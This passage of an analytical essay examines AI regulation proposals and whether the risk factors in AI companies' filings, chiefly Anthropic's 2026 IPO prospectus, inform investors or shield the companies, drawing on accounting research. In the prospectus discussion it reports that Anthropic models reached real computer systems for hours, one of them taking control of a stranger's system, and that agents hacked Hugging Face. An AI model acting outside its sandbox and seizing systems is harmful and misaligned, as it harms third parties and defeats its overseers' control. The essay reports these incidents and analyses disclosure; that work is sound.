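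By November 30 Amodei's public position was much stronger than the draft. In his second essay on pacing, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and a way to pace the most advanced models. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a later passage in which Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Cimino had said in October that the pacing ideas were too new for Anthropic to have turned them into legal text. That may be true, but it does not explain the draft's treatment of the states, which had nothing to do with pacing.

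### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for regulating frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified "far more fully" how federal law would override state law than how to measure risks, set thresholds or assess models. The override could take effect at once, while others would have to build most of the safety regime later.

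In September, OpenAI called for shared national and international standards, including common measurements and rules for reporting incidents, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. In the same document, it listed building an automated AI researcher among its main goals. It planned to work with that researcher on alignment and to find ways for people to remain part of the process. Building such a researcher is close to the development that Amodei wants a speed limit for.

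The November proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further than either document because it would cap how capable AI may become relative to people. The cap could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, Faisal reports. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

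A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure for a cap on model ability, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the cap would be a minimum perplexity.

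On December 4 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so Kaplan thought the cap would push companies to use more reinforcement learning. This is a serious objection because a developer could stay under the cap while its models became more dangerous.

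The proposal matches Altman's warnings about losing control more closely than anything OpenAI had told lawmakers before. But it is an appeal to other companies, and until they agree on a limit, OpenAI alone decides whether it is keeping its promise not to give up human control for superintelligence.

### The investors' lobbying

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI, campaigned against SB 1047 and told the White House in 2025 that laws should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate the development of models. In a 2023 essay, its co-founder Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that AI isn't alive and doesn't want anything. He has also argued that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented.

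Andreessen is at least consistent, since he thinks the catastrophe is imaginary and opposes laws to prevent it. But his argument is weak, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face did so whether or not they wanted anything in the human sense.

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees, with more than $100 million in commitments. It favors a single national framework over state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules.

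Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the largest donors to Leading the Future. He gave the money personally, so it isn't evidence of OpenAI's position. But he is one of the two people who signed the proposal to limit superintelligence, and he has helped pay for a campaign against the author of a state AI safety law. He might reply that he wants federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones, which was also OpenAI's stated position in 2024.

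### Would someone who feared catastrophe support the rules?

In 2024, two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when an actual bill was proposed. Their criticism implies that he didn't really believe his warnings.

The argument is strongest against leaders who blame competition for the danger. Amodei and Altman have both said that the industry is moving too fast, and a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A binding law solves that problem by slowing everyone. Anyone who sincerely believes that competition causes the danger should find such a law more attractive than a skeptic would.

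But someone can fear a catastrophe and still oppose a bad bill. A law that regulated the wrong models, as Newsom thought SB 1047 did, could waste effort and discredit better laws. This argument is more convincing from a company that offers an alternative that would deal with the danger. Anthropic asked for specific changes to SB 1047, got most of them and then leaned toward support. OpenAI called for federal regulation instead, and the version it proposed in 2025 was voluntary.

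The other reply is that strict rules in one place may only move the danger elsewhere. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, instead argues that the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. He thinks an agreement would probably be needed because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China.

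Whether a domestic rule helps depends on how much risk it removes at home and how much it adds abroad. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, with 8 points coming from American developers and 2 from everyone else. If a law halves the American share, the total falls to 6%. The foreign share would have to more than triple, from 2 points to over 6, before the law did more harm than good. That could happen if the law let a reckless foreign developer take the lead, but it seems unlikely for a law that requires audits or incident reports, which would hardly slow anyone down. The possibility is also a poor argument against a state law that covers all the large American developers.

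Support for a law doesn't prove sincerity either, since a law can place little burden on the company that backs it, and critics have long accused Anthropic of using its warnings to win rules that suit it. Support for a rule that would hamper the company's own work is better evidence. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If every upgrade counted and the next one also took ten weeks, Anthropic's researchers would have to do without their best model for most or all of those ten weeks.

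For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposes that six generations of models might be left once AI starts improving itself, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

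## When do risk factors inform investors, and when do they only protect the company?

A warning in a prospectus is, on its own, weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe, because adding it costs almost nothing and can help the company in court. Supporting a law that would slow the company's own research is stronger evidence, because it can cost the company a great deal.

Accounting and finance scholars have spent about twenty years testing whether investors learn anything from such warnings. Most have studied American annual reports, where the SEC has required a risk factors section since December 2005. Some found that investors respond to these sections, while others found that most of the text has no effect. The results differ largely because companies wrote the warnings at different times and worded them differently.

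### How researchers measure what investors learn

An investor who learns something new from a filing should act on it, perhaps by selling shares or revising a forecast. Researchers therefore treat market movements after a company files as evidence that the filing contained new information.

The most direct evidence that a filing informed investors is an abnormal return, the part of a share's rise or fall that the wider market doesn't explain. Suppose a share usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%. If the market falls 1% in the three days around the filing and the share falls 3%, the abnormal return is −1.8%. The share's beta, its sensitivity to the market, is 1.2 in this example and can also change after a filing. Investors care about beta because owning many companies doesn't protect them from it, though it does protect them from most of the remaining volatility, the price swings specific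 to one company.

Trading volume can rise even if the price stays the same, because some investors take a warning as bad news and sell to others who had expected worse. Researchers also look at the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share, which tends to widen when dealers suspect that some traders know more than others. Finally, they look at how much analysts' forecasts differ and how accurate they are.

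All these measures pick up other things too. An annual report also contains the accounts, and a share's volatility over the next year depends on whatever happens that year. Investors know that an airline with heavy debts is risky without reading its filing. To deal with this, researchers estimate how much a company of a given size, debt and past volatility would normally write about its risks, then study how far the actual amount differs. If similar companies write 9,000 words and this one writes 12,000, the extra 3,000 words are the unexpected part.

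### Longer warnings and riskier shares

Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences containing words about risk or uncertainty in annual reports from 1994 to 2007. When a company added such sentences, its share price became more volatile, trading rose around the filing, and analysts' forecast revisions varied more. One of their examples is Take-Two Interactive, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, which warned in January 2006 that it might lose key staff at the studio that made the game. The standard deviation of its daily returns rose from 2.6% in the 60 days before the filing to 3.1% in the 60 days after.

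The same study may give critics of risk factors some support. The effects were weaker for the part of a company's warnings that differed from its industry's, so investors may have been learning more about the industry than about the company.

The best-known evidence that risk factors inform investors comes from their first years in annual reports. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, studied 9,076 reports. They counted all the words in each risk factors section and, separately, the words from a list of risk terms sorted into financial, tax, legal, economy-wide and company-specific risks.

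Companies facing more risk wrote more about it, and what they wrote matched the risks they faced. Those with more debt devoted more of the section to financial risk, and those with more volatile share prices devoted more to company-specific risk. Investors also seemed to respond. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of disclosure was associated with a 2.5% higher beta and 1.9% higher volatility the following year. When a company disclosed more risk than expected, its share price tended to fall around the filing date, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed afterwards.

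The effects are modest but large enough to matter to investors. A 2.5% rise takes a beta of 1 to 1.025. If shareholders demand an extra 5% a year for bearing the market's risk, they would now demand another 0.125 percentage points a year from this company. If they had valued its shares at 20 times its yearly payout, the price would fall by about 2.4%.

Campbell and colleagues accept that much of the text is useless. They quote a 2009 report in which the gun maker Remington Arms warned that weather and "other Acts of God" might destroy the goods in its warehouses. They find that the sections were informative on average despite such passages, but this doesn't show that investors read them. Managers who see trouble coming may write more, and the trouble itself may then make the shares more volatile. In that case the warning would be informative even if no investor noticed it.

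### Names, dates and sums of money

Length is a crude measure of how informative a risk section is, since a company can add words without adding facts. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured specificity instead. They used software to count the names of people, places and organizations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, then divided the total by the length of the section. Their example of a specific sentence is "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", which names a place and a company. A vaguer version would say that one of the company's segments relies on one supplier. Accounting students scored a sample of the sections by hand, and their scores largely matched the software's.

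In a sample of 14,865 annual reports filed between 2006 and 2011, about 5% of the words in the risk factors were specific on average, a smaller share than in the rest of the report. Companies lengthened their risk factors over the period, but they added specific details more slowly than words.

When specificity was one standard deviation higher, the price reaction was 0.08 percentage points larger and trading was about 2% higher. The average share moved 4% up or down in those three days, so that difference in price reaction is a fiftieth of a typical move. It is too small to see in a single company's share price, and the researchers could detect it only because they had thousands of filings. Sums of money and dates were the details that mattered most.

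The researchers applied each company's 2006 specificity score to its filings from 2001 to 2004, before annual reports had to include a risk factors section. The scores didn't predict the price reactions to those filings, which makes it less likely that companies that write specifically are just the kind whose shares jump whenever they file.

They also studied analysts at Morgan Stanley, who since 2007 have had to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company as well as a central one. A wide range should mean the analyst thinks the share price could end up far from the central valuation. In a sample of 627 cases, share prices a year later were further from the central valuation when the range was wide, but only for companies with very specific risk factors. For companies with very vague ones, the range wasn't a reliable guide.

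Hope and colleagues think companies stay vague partly to keep secrets from competitors. They found that the market reacted to specificity only among companies that reported no research and development spending. Most technology companies do report it, so the result may not carry over to them. Either investors learn less from these companies' specific details, or too few of the companies give any for the effect to show.

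The measure is also flawed because a company could raise its score by listing every city in which it has an office, while the sentence "Our product could kill every customer who uses it" would score zero.

Experiments suggest that specific warnings don't always deter investors. In *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, specific detail about the causes of a risk made participants more willing to invest, because the uncertainty seemed more knowable. Detail about its consequences didn't have the same effect. In *Fruitless effort?*, amateur investors judged a company more favorably when it described specifically how it managed its risks than when it gave no description. So a company may benefit from candor, at least about causes and precautions, which makes vagueness harder to justify as a way to protect the share price.

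### What changes in wording predict

Most companies start each year's report from last year's text, so a lawyer who changes a paragraph must have had a reason. Investors may learn more from the change than from the paragraph itself.

Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, tested this on American quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014. They used four measures of how similar each report was to the company's previous one. One is the smallest number of edits needed to turn the old text into the new. In an example from NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, a company that used to expect demand to increase now expects "worldwide" demand to increase, which counts as one edit.

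The researchers then calculated that an investor who bought shares in the companies that had changed their reports least, and bet against those that had changed them most, would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, beyond what the shares' ordinary risks would explain. The highest return came from trading on changes in the risk factors section, which predicted returns better than changes in management's discussion of the results. Changes in annual reports also predicted bankruptcies and lower profits.

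Yet share prices didn't react when the reports came out. Investors took months to respond, apparently because few of them compared one year's text with the last. This complicates any study that relies on the market's immediate reaction, since an unchanged share price could mean either that a warning contained no useful information or that hardly anybody read it.

Investors seem to notice updates that are easier to see. Companies must revise their risk factors in a quarterly report if the risks have changed materially, and many have nothing to add. Filzen's *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that did add something had significantly lower abnormal returns around the filing date than companies that didn't. An update stands out in a short quarterly section, while the same edit in an annual report may be buried in 50 pages of old text.

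The 1.88% is the best result among several versions of the strategy, and a real investor would also have paid trading costs. The method also doesn't distinguish important edits from trivial ones. Replacing "hackers could enter our systems" with "hackers have entered our systems" changes one word and an ending, so the software would rate the two sentences as nearly identical.

### Most types of warning have no measurable effect

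*Simultaneously Discovering and Quantifying Risk Types from Textual Risk Disclosures* (Bao and Datta, 2014) tested whether investors saw a company as riskier after it wrote more about a given type of risk. To identify the types, Bao and Datta wrote a program that reads thousands of risk factors and groups them by which words tend to appear together. For instance, it might put sentences about patents and infringement in one type and sentences about interest rates and borrowing in another.

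About two-thirds of the types of risk disclosed made no significant difference to how risky investors thought the company was. Three types, covering the wider economy and the difficulty of raising cash or selling assets, made investors see the company as riskier. Five types that concerned the company alone made them see it as less risky. A warning can reassure investors if it reduces their uncertainty. For example, investors who know that a company faces a lawsuit, but not how serious it is, may worry less after reading about it.

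These results are compatible with Campbell and colleagues' average. If a few types of warning raise perceived risk substantially and most have no effect, the section as a whole will look mildly informative. But a company's long list of warnings then deserves much less credit than the average suggests.

Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) pose a bigger challenge in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* They suspected that the favorable evidence came mostly from before the financial crisis, so they compared filings from 2006–2008 with filings from 2009–2014. Share, bond and option prices all reacted to unexpected risk disclosures in the earlier period, but the reactions were much smaller in the later one.

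The decline came from new warnings, which ought to contain news, rather than from repeated old ones. After the crisis, risk factors were also less closely related to the Altman Z-score, which combines several accounting ratios to estimate how close a company is to bankruptcy. So investors' inattention can't fully explain the decline. Companies seem to have started adding warnings that had less to do with their actual condition, perhaps because their lawyers had learned from the crisis to leave nothing out.

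This is hard to reconcile with *Lazy Prices*, which found that changes in wording predict bankruptcies. The two studies overlap in time but ask different questions. *Lazy Prices* pooled twenty years of data and compared companies whose wording changed most with those whose wording changed least, so a strong relationship in the early years could hide a weaker one later. It is also possible that a heavily rewritten report indicates trouble even if the average new warning doesn't.

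The SEC's 2020 amendments, which told companies to concentrate on material risks, were partly an attempt to fix this. *The materiality of risk factor disclosures through a structural topic model* (Heyvaert, Stouthuysen and Verdonck, 2024) tested their effect using filings from 2006 to 2023. It measured how closely each company's share price moves with the rest of the market, on the theory that the price moves more independently when investors have good information about the company. It concluded that some types of risk disclosure hadn't improved. Companies also kept adding new subjects. By 2024, a fifth of the large companies covered by Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024) listed three or more risks from AI.

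### What companies gain in court

If investors learn nothing from many risk warnings, companies must have another reason to write them. The obvious one is that warnings give a company's forecasts legal protection.

Between 1996 and 2005, this protection was available for annual reports, but the SEC didn't yet require those reports to include risk factors, so companies could choose whether to write them. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared companies that were likely to face shareholder lawsuits with companies that weren't. They measured how long the risk factors were, how much companies rewrote them each year and how easy they were to read.

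Before the SEC began requiring risk factors in 2005, companies at greater risk of a lawsuit wrote more about their risks, updated their warnings more and made them more readable. Investors could also learn more from their warnings about how risky the shares would be. When the requirement arrived, the other companies improved on all three measures, and most of the difference disappeared. Fear of lawsuits had evidently led the companies most exposed to them to write useful warnings, and the SEC's rule led the rest to write something similar.

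Judges had encouraged companies to update their cautions as their risks changed. Nelson and Pritchard cite a 2004 appeals court ruling against the medical company Baxter, which had left its cautions unchanged while its risks changed. The court held that such cautions might not qualify for the safe harbor for forward-looking statements.

In practice, judges have been less likely to find a company's warnings inadequate when they were longer and less specific, according to *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021). The study covers more than 500 court opinions from 1996 to 2015 in cases where shareholders had sued over forecasts, and it controls for the company's industry, its risks and the region's courts. In over 80% of the opinions, the judge ruled explicitly on whether the warnings were adequate.

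This is the reverse of what Congress and the SEC tell companies to do. Cazier and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a general warning covers more of what might go wrong. A warning about a fire at a supplier's factory doesn't protect the company if the supplier goes on strike, but "problems with our suppliers" covers both. Second, judges seem to use length as a shortcut for deciding whether warnings are adequate. One judge, dismissing a suit against Motorola, noted that its risk factors extended "beyond eight pages".

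The SEC's staff were less likely to send a letter criticizing a company's risk factors if the wording resembled that of other companies in its industry. Companies have good reason to avoid such letters. When shareholders sued Credit Suisse over its mortgage investments, they relied heavily on an SEC letter that had criticized its risk disclosures, and the bank settled for $70 million. A director at one of the big four accounting firms told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of risk factors and SEC letters to help its clients write their own risk factors. This helps clients avoid criticism from the SEC, but it will also make companies' warnings sound alike.

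The court rulings cover only companies that shareholders sued, so they wouldn't show whether specific warnings deter lawsuits. Still, a lawyer who has read these cases would probably advise a client to write long disclosures that name few specific risks.

*Bogging Down Investors* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports this by examining a 1999 Ninth Circuit ruling that made shareholder suits harder to win in the western states. The companies it protected began to write more readable reports with fewer cautions about risk. Some of the difficult prose in American filings is therefore a response to the threat of lawsuits and would go away without it.

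Prospectuses for new shares work a little differently because the liability is stricter. In principle, a company about to list can protect itself either by disclosing more or by selling the shares at a lower price. A lower price helps because buyers can usually recover damages only if the shares fall below what they paid in the offering. Fuller disclosure may therefore let the company sell its shares at a smaller discount.

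### Can a warning do both?

A warning can inform investors and protect the company at the same time. The voluntary warnings of 1996 to 2005 did both, though companies wrote them to protect themselves.

Risk factors that protect a company can also lead it to disclose more elsewhere. HKUST's *How cautionary language help companies avoid lawsuits and encourage information* (2022), a summary by researchers in Hong Kong, describes companies that hadn't published risk factors until the SEC made them. These companies then became more willing than others to discuss their prospects, mostly in optimistic terms, and investors ended up better informed about them. Legal protection made managers less afraid to say what they expected, so investors would have benefited even if they found the risk factors themselves useless.

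Informing investors and protecting the company conflict over which companies include a warning and how they word it. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's safety controls are bad. She then reads in its annual report that the controls might fail. If 95% of companies with bad controls include that warning and so do 90% of companies with good controls, she should raise her estimate only to 10.5%. If 60% of companies with bad controls include it and 10% of those with good controls do, she should raise it to 40%.

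An investor may learn something from a risk warning in one case and little from the same wording in another. She learns little when careful companies have as much reason to include the warning as careless ones, and the legal protection it offers gives them that reason. This is probably what happened after the financial crisis. A warning starts as a sign of trouble at one company, other companies copy it to protect themselves, and soon it no longer distinguishes one company from another.

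Her best defense is to look for things that a company in good health wouldn't write or couldn't.

### Four tests for a warning

The studies suggest four checks that an ordinary reader can do on a single document. Statistical evidence supports all of them except the one about past events, whose effect nobody seems to have measured on a large scale. The case for that check comes from the courts.

| Test | What to ask | Evidence for it | How it can mislead |
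|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Does the warning give names, dates or sums that belong to this company? | Hope and colleagues: larger price reactions and better analysts' ranges | Trivial details score well, and a grave danger may have none |
| Change | Has the company reworded the warning since its last filing? | Cohen and colleagues: rewritten reports predict poor returns | Many edits are tidying, and a first filing has no published predecessor |
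| Past events | Does the company report what has happened as having happened? | Court rulings on Google+ and Facebook | The company chooses which events to include |
| Investor response | Did prices, trading or forecasts move when the warning appeared? | Campbell and colleagues: higher beta and volatility | Investors may be slow, or may be reacting to other news |

I would give the most weight to the check for past events, because a healthy company can't truthfully describe an accident it never had. The threat of a lawsuit also pushes companies to disclose such events, now that more shareholders are suing over risks that had already come about, according to *Clarifying the Legal Standard for Risk Factor Disclosures* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). A specific account of a past accident, with its date and cost, passes two of the checks at once and is worth more than many pages about what might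 go wrong.

The next thing to look for is a change in a risk factor's wording. Changes are easy to find and have the largest measured effect, but a person has to read them because software can't distinguish an admission from a correction. Microsoft, for example, made a small but important edit when it went from warning that its AI might misbehave to admitting that it had.

Investor response is the weakest of the four for a single company. A strong reaction shows that investors learned something, though it may have been about profits. A lack of reaction tells us little, because *Lazy Prices* suggests that investors can miss valuable information for months. An effect of 8 basis points would also be too small to detect in one company's share price.

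### Risks that have never happened

All of this research depends on companies getting into trouble fairly often. Researchers can say that risk factors reflect real danger because some of the companies later lost money, became more volatile or went bankrupt, and others didn't. Hope and colleagues cite an older observation that risk disclosures are hard to judge because there is no "ex-post settling up". A profit forecast proves right or wrong within a year, but if a company warns of a 5% chance of disaster and none happens, the true chance may have been 5%, lower or higher.

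With ordinary risks, researchers get around this by pooling companies. Suppose each company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of some accident every year. A sample of 14,865 annual reports should then cover about 15 accidents, enough to check roughly whether the companies that warned were the ones that suffered. But a global catastrophe would strike every company at once, so the same sample amounts to only six years of observations. At odds of 1 in 1,000 a year, there is a 99.4% chance that nothing happens in those six years, and researchers learn almost nothing about who was right to worry.

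Market prices are little help either. An abnormal return excludes movements of the whole market, so if a company's warning persuaded everyone that humanity was in more danger and all shares fell equally, the measured effect would be zero. Volatility isn't much better, because a share with a 1% chance each year of becoming worthless can have a stable price for decades.

Investors' reactions to a warning of disaster are hard to detect, even when the disaster would affect only one company. If a warning raised their estimate of the chance that the company would be wiped out next year from 1% to 1.1%, the share price should fall by about 0.1%, or 10 basis points. That is slightly more than the effect of specificity, which took nearly 15,000 filings to find. Options are a better place to look, because some pay out only if a share collapses, and Beatty and her colleagues included option prices in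 their study. But option prices would help little with warnings about the end of the world, because nobody would pay much for an option that pays out only afterwards.

Software that tests wording will also classify an honest warning of an unprecedented event as boilerplate, because the writer has no date, sum of money or list of victims to give. She could give a specific probability, but nobody could check it, and it might reflect her temperament more than the danger. She would also have little reason to edit the warning every year, even if her worry was growing.

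Legal pressure may be weaker as well. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2023), in *Economic effects of litigation risk on corporate disclosure and innovation*, modeled a manager deciding whether to reveal bad news. The threat of a lawsuit deters him from hiding it, but it also insures investors, who expect compensation if he deceives them, and this makes it easier for him to keep quiet. In the model, a lower risk of lawsuits leads managers to reveal more mildly bad news and less very bad news. The model is about one company's value, not a global catastrophe, but if it applies at all, it suggests that the threat of lawsuits matters most for getting companies to disclose the worst news.

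These studies can't show whether a warning of an unprecedented catastrophe is sincere or well founded. They are more useful for the events that would probably come before one, such as a failed safety test, a break-in or an accident that killed a few people. A company can date and describe such events and revise its account as more occur, and readers can compare that account with what other people saw.

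## Do the AI filings inform investors or shield the companies?

Anthropic's prospectus warns of a catastrophe that has never happened and also reports actual accidents. The warnings and the accident reports get very different results on the four tests from the accounting research, and the gravest warnings don't always do well.

### Specific details

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information much like a subpoena. Anthropic told investors about it the same month and said it covered consumer protection, privacy, data protection and the safety of its products (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). No other company could have used the same passage in its own filing, so it easily passes the test of specificity.

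Anthropic's warning about flaws passing from one model to the next is mostly generic. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning that, because its models help build their successors, an error in today's models "could propagate into the next versions" and get worse in ways that are hard to detect. The only specific detail in the 41-word sentence is the name Claude, which makes it 2.4% specific, about half the average that Hope and colleagues found in ordinary annual reports. A rival could replace Claude with Gemini or Grok and use the rest unchanged.

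But the second passage describes a much worse danger. The FTC's inquiry might end in a fine, whereas flaws that build up unnoticed while AI designs better AI are close to what Anthropic's scientists fear most. Anthropic could have made the passage more useful by describing a flaw that one Claude model had passed to the next, if it knew of one.

### Changed wording

The edit to the AI risk factor in which Microsoft admitted that its AI had misbehaved passes the test. The sentence about incidents that could "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society" fails because Microsoft has hardly changed it since July 2023. That sentence isn't false, but investors can't tell from comparing it in the two reports whether Microsoft thinks the danger has grown.

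Nobody can run this test on Anthropic yet, because it has filed only one prospectus. Its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and hasn't filed its first annual report either.

Comparing Anthropic's drafts is a partial substitute for comparing its filings from different years. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) puts the risk section of the September draft at about 80 pages, and the public version's runs to about 94. The page count doesn't show whether the extra pages contain new admissions or more boilerplate. The November 2 amendment is more informative, because in it Anthropic added its "may imminently" warning about AI speeding up its research. Still, lawyers always revise a prospectus while the regulator is reviewing it, so an edit made during that review is weaker evidence than one made a year later.

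The annual report will be worth checking for changes from "concerns have been raised" to "we believe" and from "may imminently meet" to "have met". It would also be informative if Anthropic still described its safeguards as incomplete but stopped saying that people had got around them.

### Things that have already happened

The strongest passage in Anthropic's risk factors describes four models that reached real computer systems. Almazora gives details that make it more useful. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. They happened because a mistake during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner left the models connected to the internet when they were supposed to be cut off. The model that took control of a stranger's system had been working on an impossible task. Anthropic notified everyone affected, suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments.

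An investor can learn a lot from this, including that the failure began with a human error, that it lasted more than a day in at least one case, and that the company's response will slow some of its work. She can also see that, as an awkward side effect, Anthropic has suspended some of its tests of how dangerous a model's hacking skills are.

The company's general warning, quoted by Nolan, is that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". One of Anthropic's models had already taken harmful actions independently. The warning is still accurate because it includes the words "at scale", and Anthropic reported the incident in the same document, so a court probably wouldn't find the sentence misleading. On its own, though, the warning fails because it says only that such actions "could" happen.

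Another sentence falls between the two. Anthropic wrote that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with the help of AI, disclosing past attacks but not whose AI was used. In November 2025, Anthropic had announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign.

SpaceX's prospectus of May 2026 is a clearer failure. It warned that Grok's "Spicy" mode for making images carried heightened risks, including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". Grok had produced sexualized images of real people several months earlier. Even if SpaceX described the resulting investigations on another page, the word "potential" presents something that had already happened as only a possibility, which is the mistake that cost Alphabet $350 million.

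### Investors' reactions

Anthropic's shares weren't trading on October 26, when it published the prospectus, so nobody can measure how their price reacted.

The clearest market reaction came from revenue news rather than a risk factor. When news came out that Anthropic's revenue had grown by "only" 45% in the third quarter, prediction markets cut their estimate of the company's value by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is around $60 billion. Nobody seems to have recorded a similar drop after the filing's sentence about existential risk, so on the available evidence that sentence appears not to have affected the company's valuation. Even the 4% is a rough figure, however, because prediction markets on a private company are small and the revenue news arrived at about the same time as the filing.

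### What the $83 price can and can't show

On November 18, 2026, about three weeks after it published the warnings, Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83. The price was above the $70 to $78 range it had first suggested and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Anthropic also sold 980 million shares instead of the 825 million it had planned.

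Demand was strong at that price. The banks bought all the extra shares their option allowed, raising the offering to about $93.5 billion, and seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). The shares opened the next morning at $111.50, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026).

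Neither the first-day gain nor the price above the range shows that investors dismissed the 93 pages of warnings. The gain was ordinary, since newly listed American companies have gained about 19% on average on their first day since 1980. Anthropic set the price range after the warnings were public, having left it blank in its October filing. The increase from $78 to $83 therefore reflects what the banks learned from buyers in November, when investors had already had time to read about existential risk.

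There are at least four explanations for the price, and each would have led to roughly the same result.

Investors may already have known about the risk of extinction. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that models at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, and it recalled a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) published joke risk factors on September 10, before Reuters described the real wording on September 29. In one of the jokes, management called the collapse of civilization an acceptable consequence of its mission. If buyers had taken all this into account, they learned nothing new about extinction from the prospectus. But this explanation works less well for the 10 to 34 hours that models spent loose on the internet.

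Investors may not have believed the warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert who said this was "not an ordinary technology risk", but it also cites Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, on how common sprawling lists of risks are. Investors used to skipping such lists might well have skipped this one. They might also have reasoned that a company wouldn't sell shares if it expected to end the world.

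Investors may have believed the risk of extinction was real but had no way to price it. Extinction would make both shares and bonds worthless, so a buyer could fully accept Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and still offer $83.

Or they may have thought the likely gains were worth the risk. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that the investment bank Needham advised clients to buy on the first day and set a target of $150 a share.

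The share price can't separate these explanations. Suppose investors assign probability *p* to an accident that makes the shares worthless while the rest of the economy carries on, and a share is worth *V* if that doesn't happen. Ignoring interest, the price is (1 − *p*)*V*. The price was about $83, which many pairs of *p* and *V* would produce.

| Chance that the shares become worthless | Value of a share otherwise |
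|---|---|
| 0% | $83 |
| 10% | $92 |
| 25% | $111 |
| 45% | $151 |

An investor who thought Needham's $150 was right if all went well could have paid $83 and expected to break even on average, even if she saw a 45% chance of losing everything. An investor who thought Anthropic was perfectly safe would have paid the same if she expected it to grow more slowly.

Real prices involve more unknowns than these two. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, notes that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors, who may have been buying stock in a company whose product they use. The offering covered only about 6% of the company, so a fairly small group of optimists could set the price, and pessimists have few ways to bet against a stock in its first days. The wider market was also falling, with US indexes at seven-month lows, as Stan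 (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Oreskovic also mentions a leadership shake-up at Nvidia and public anger about data centers.

Fear of AI may even have raised demand for AI companies' shares. A lawyer who expects Claude to take her job might respond to a warning about mass unemployment by buying Anthropic's shares as insurance, because they should do well if AI replaces her.

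To separate the explanations, researchers would need an otherwise identical company that had left the warnings out. SpaceX listed in June at $1.77 trillion without warning of extinction, but it is an imperfect comparison because it also launches rockets. The next best test would be a surprising warning on a day when Anthropic's shares are already trading and no other news comes out. Its annual report will come close, although by then investors will know what kind of warnings to expect.

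### Do interest rates reflect fear of catastrophe?

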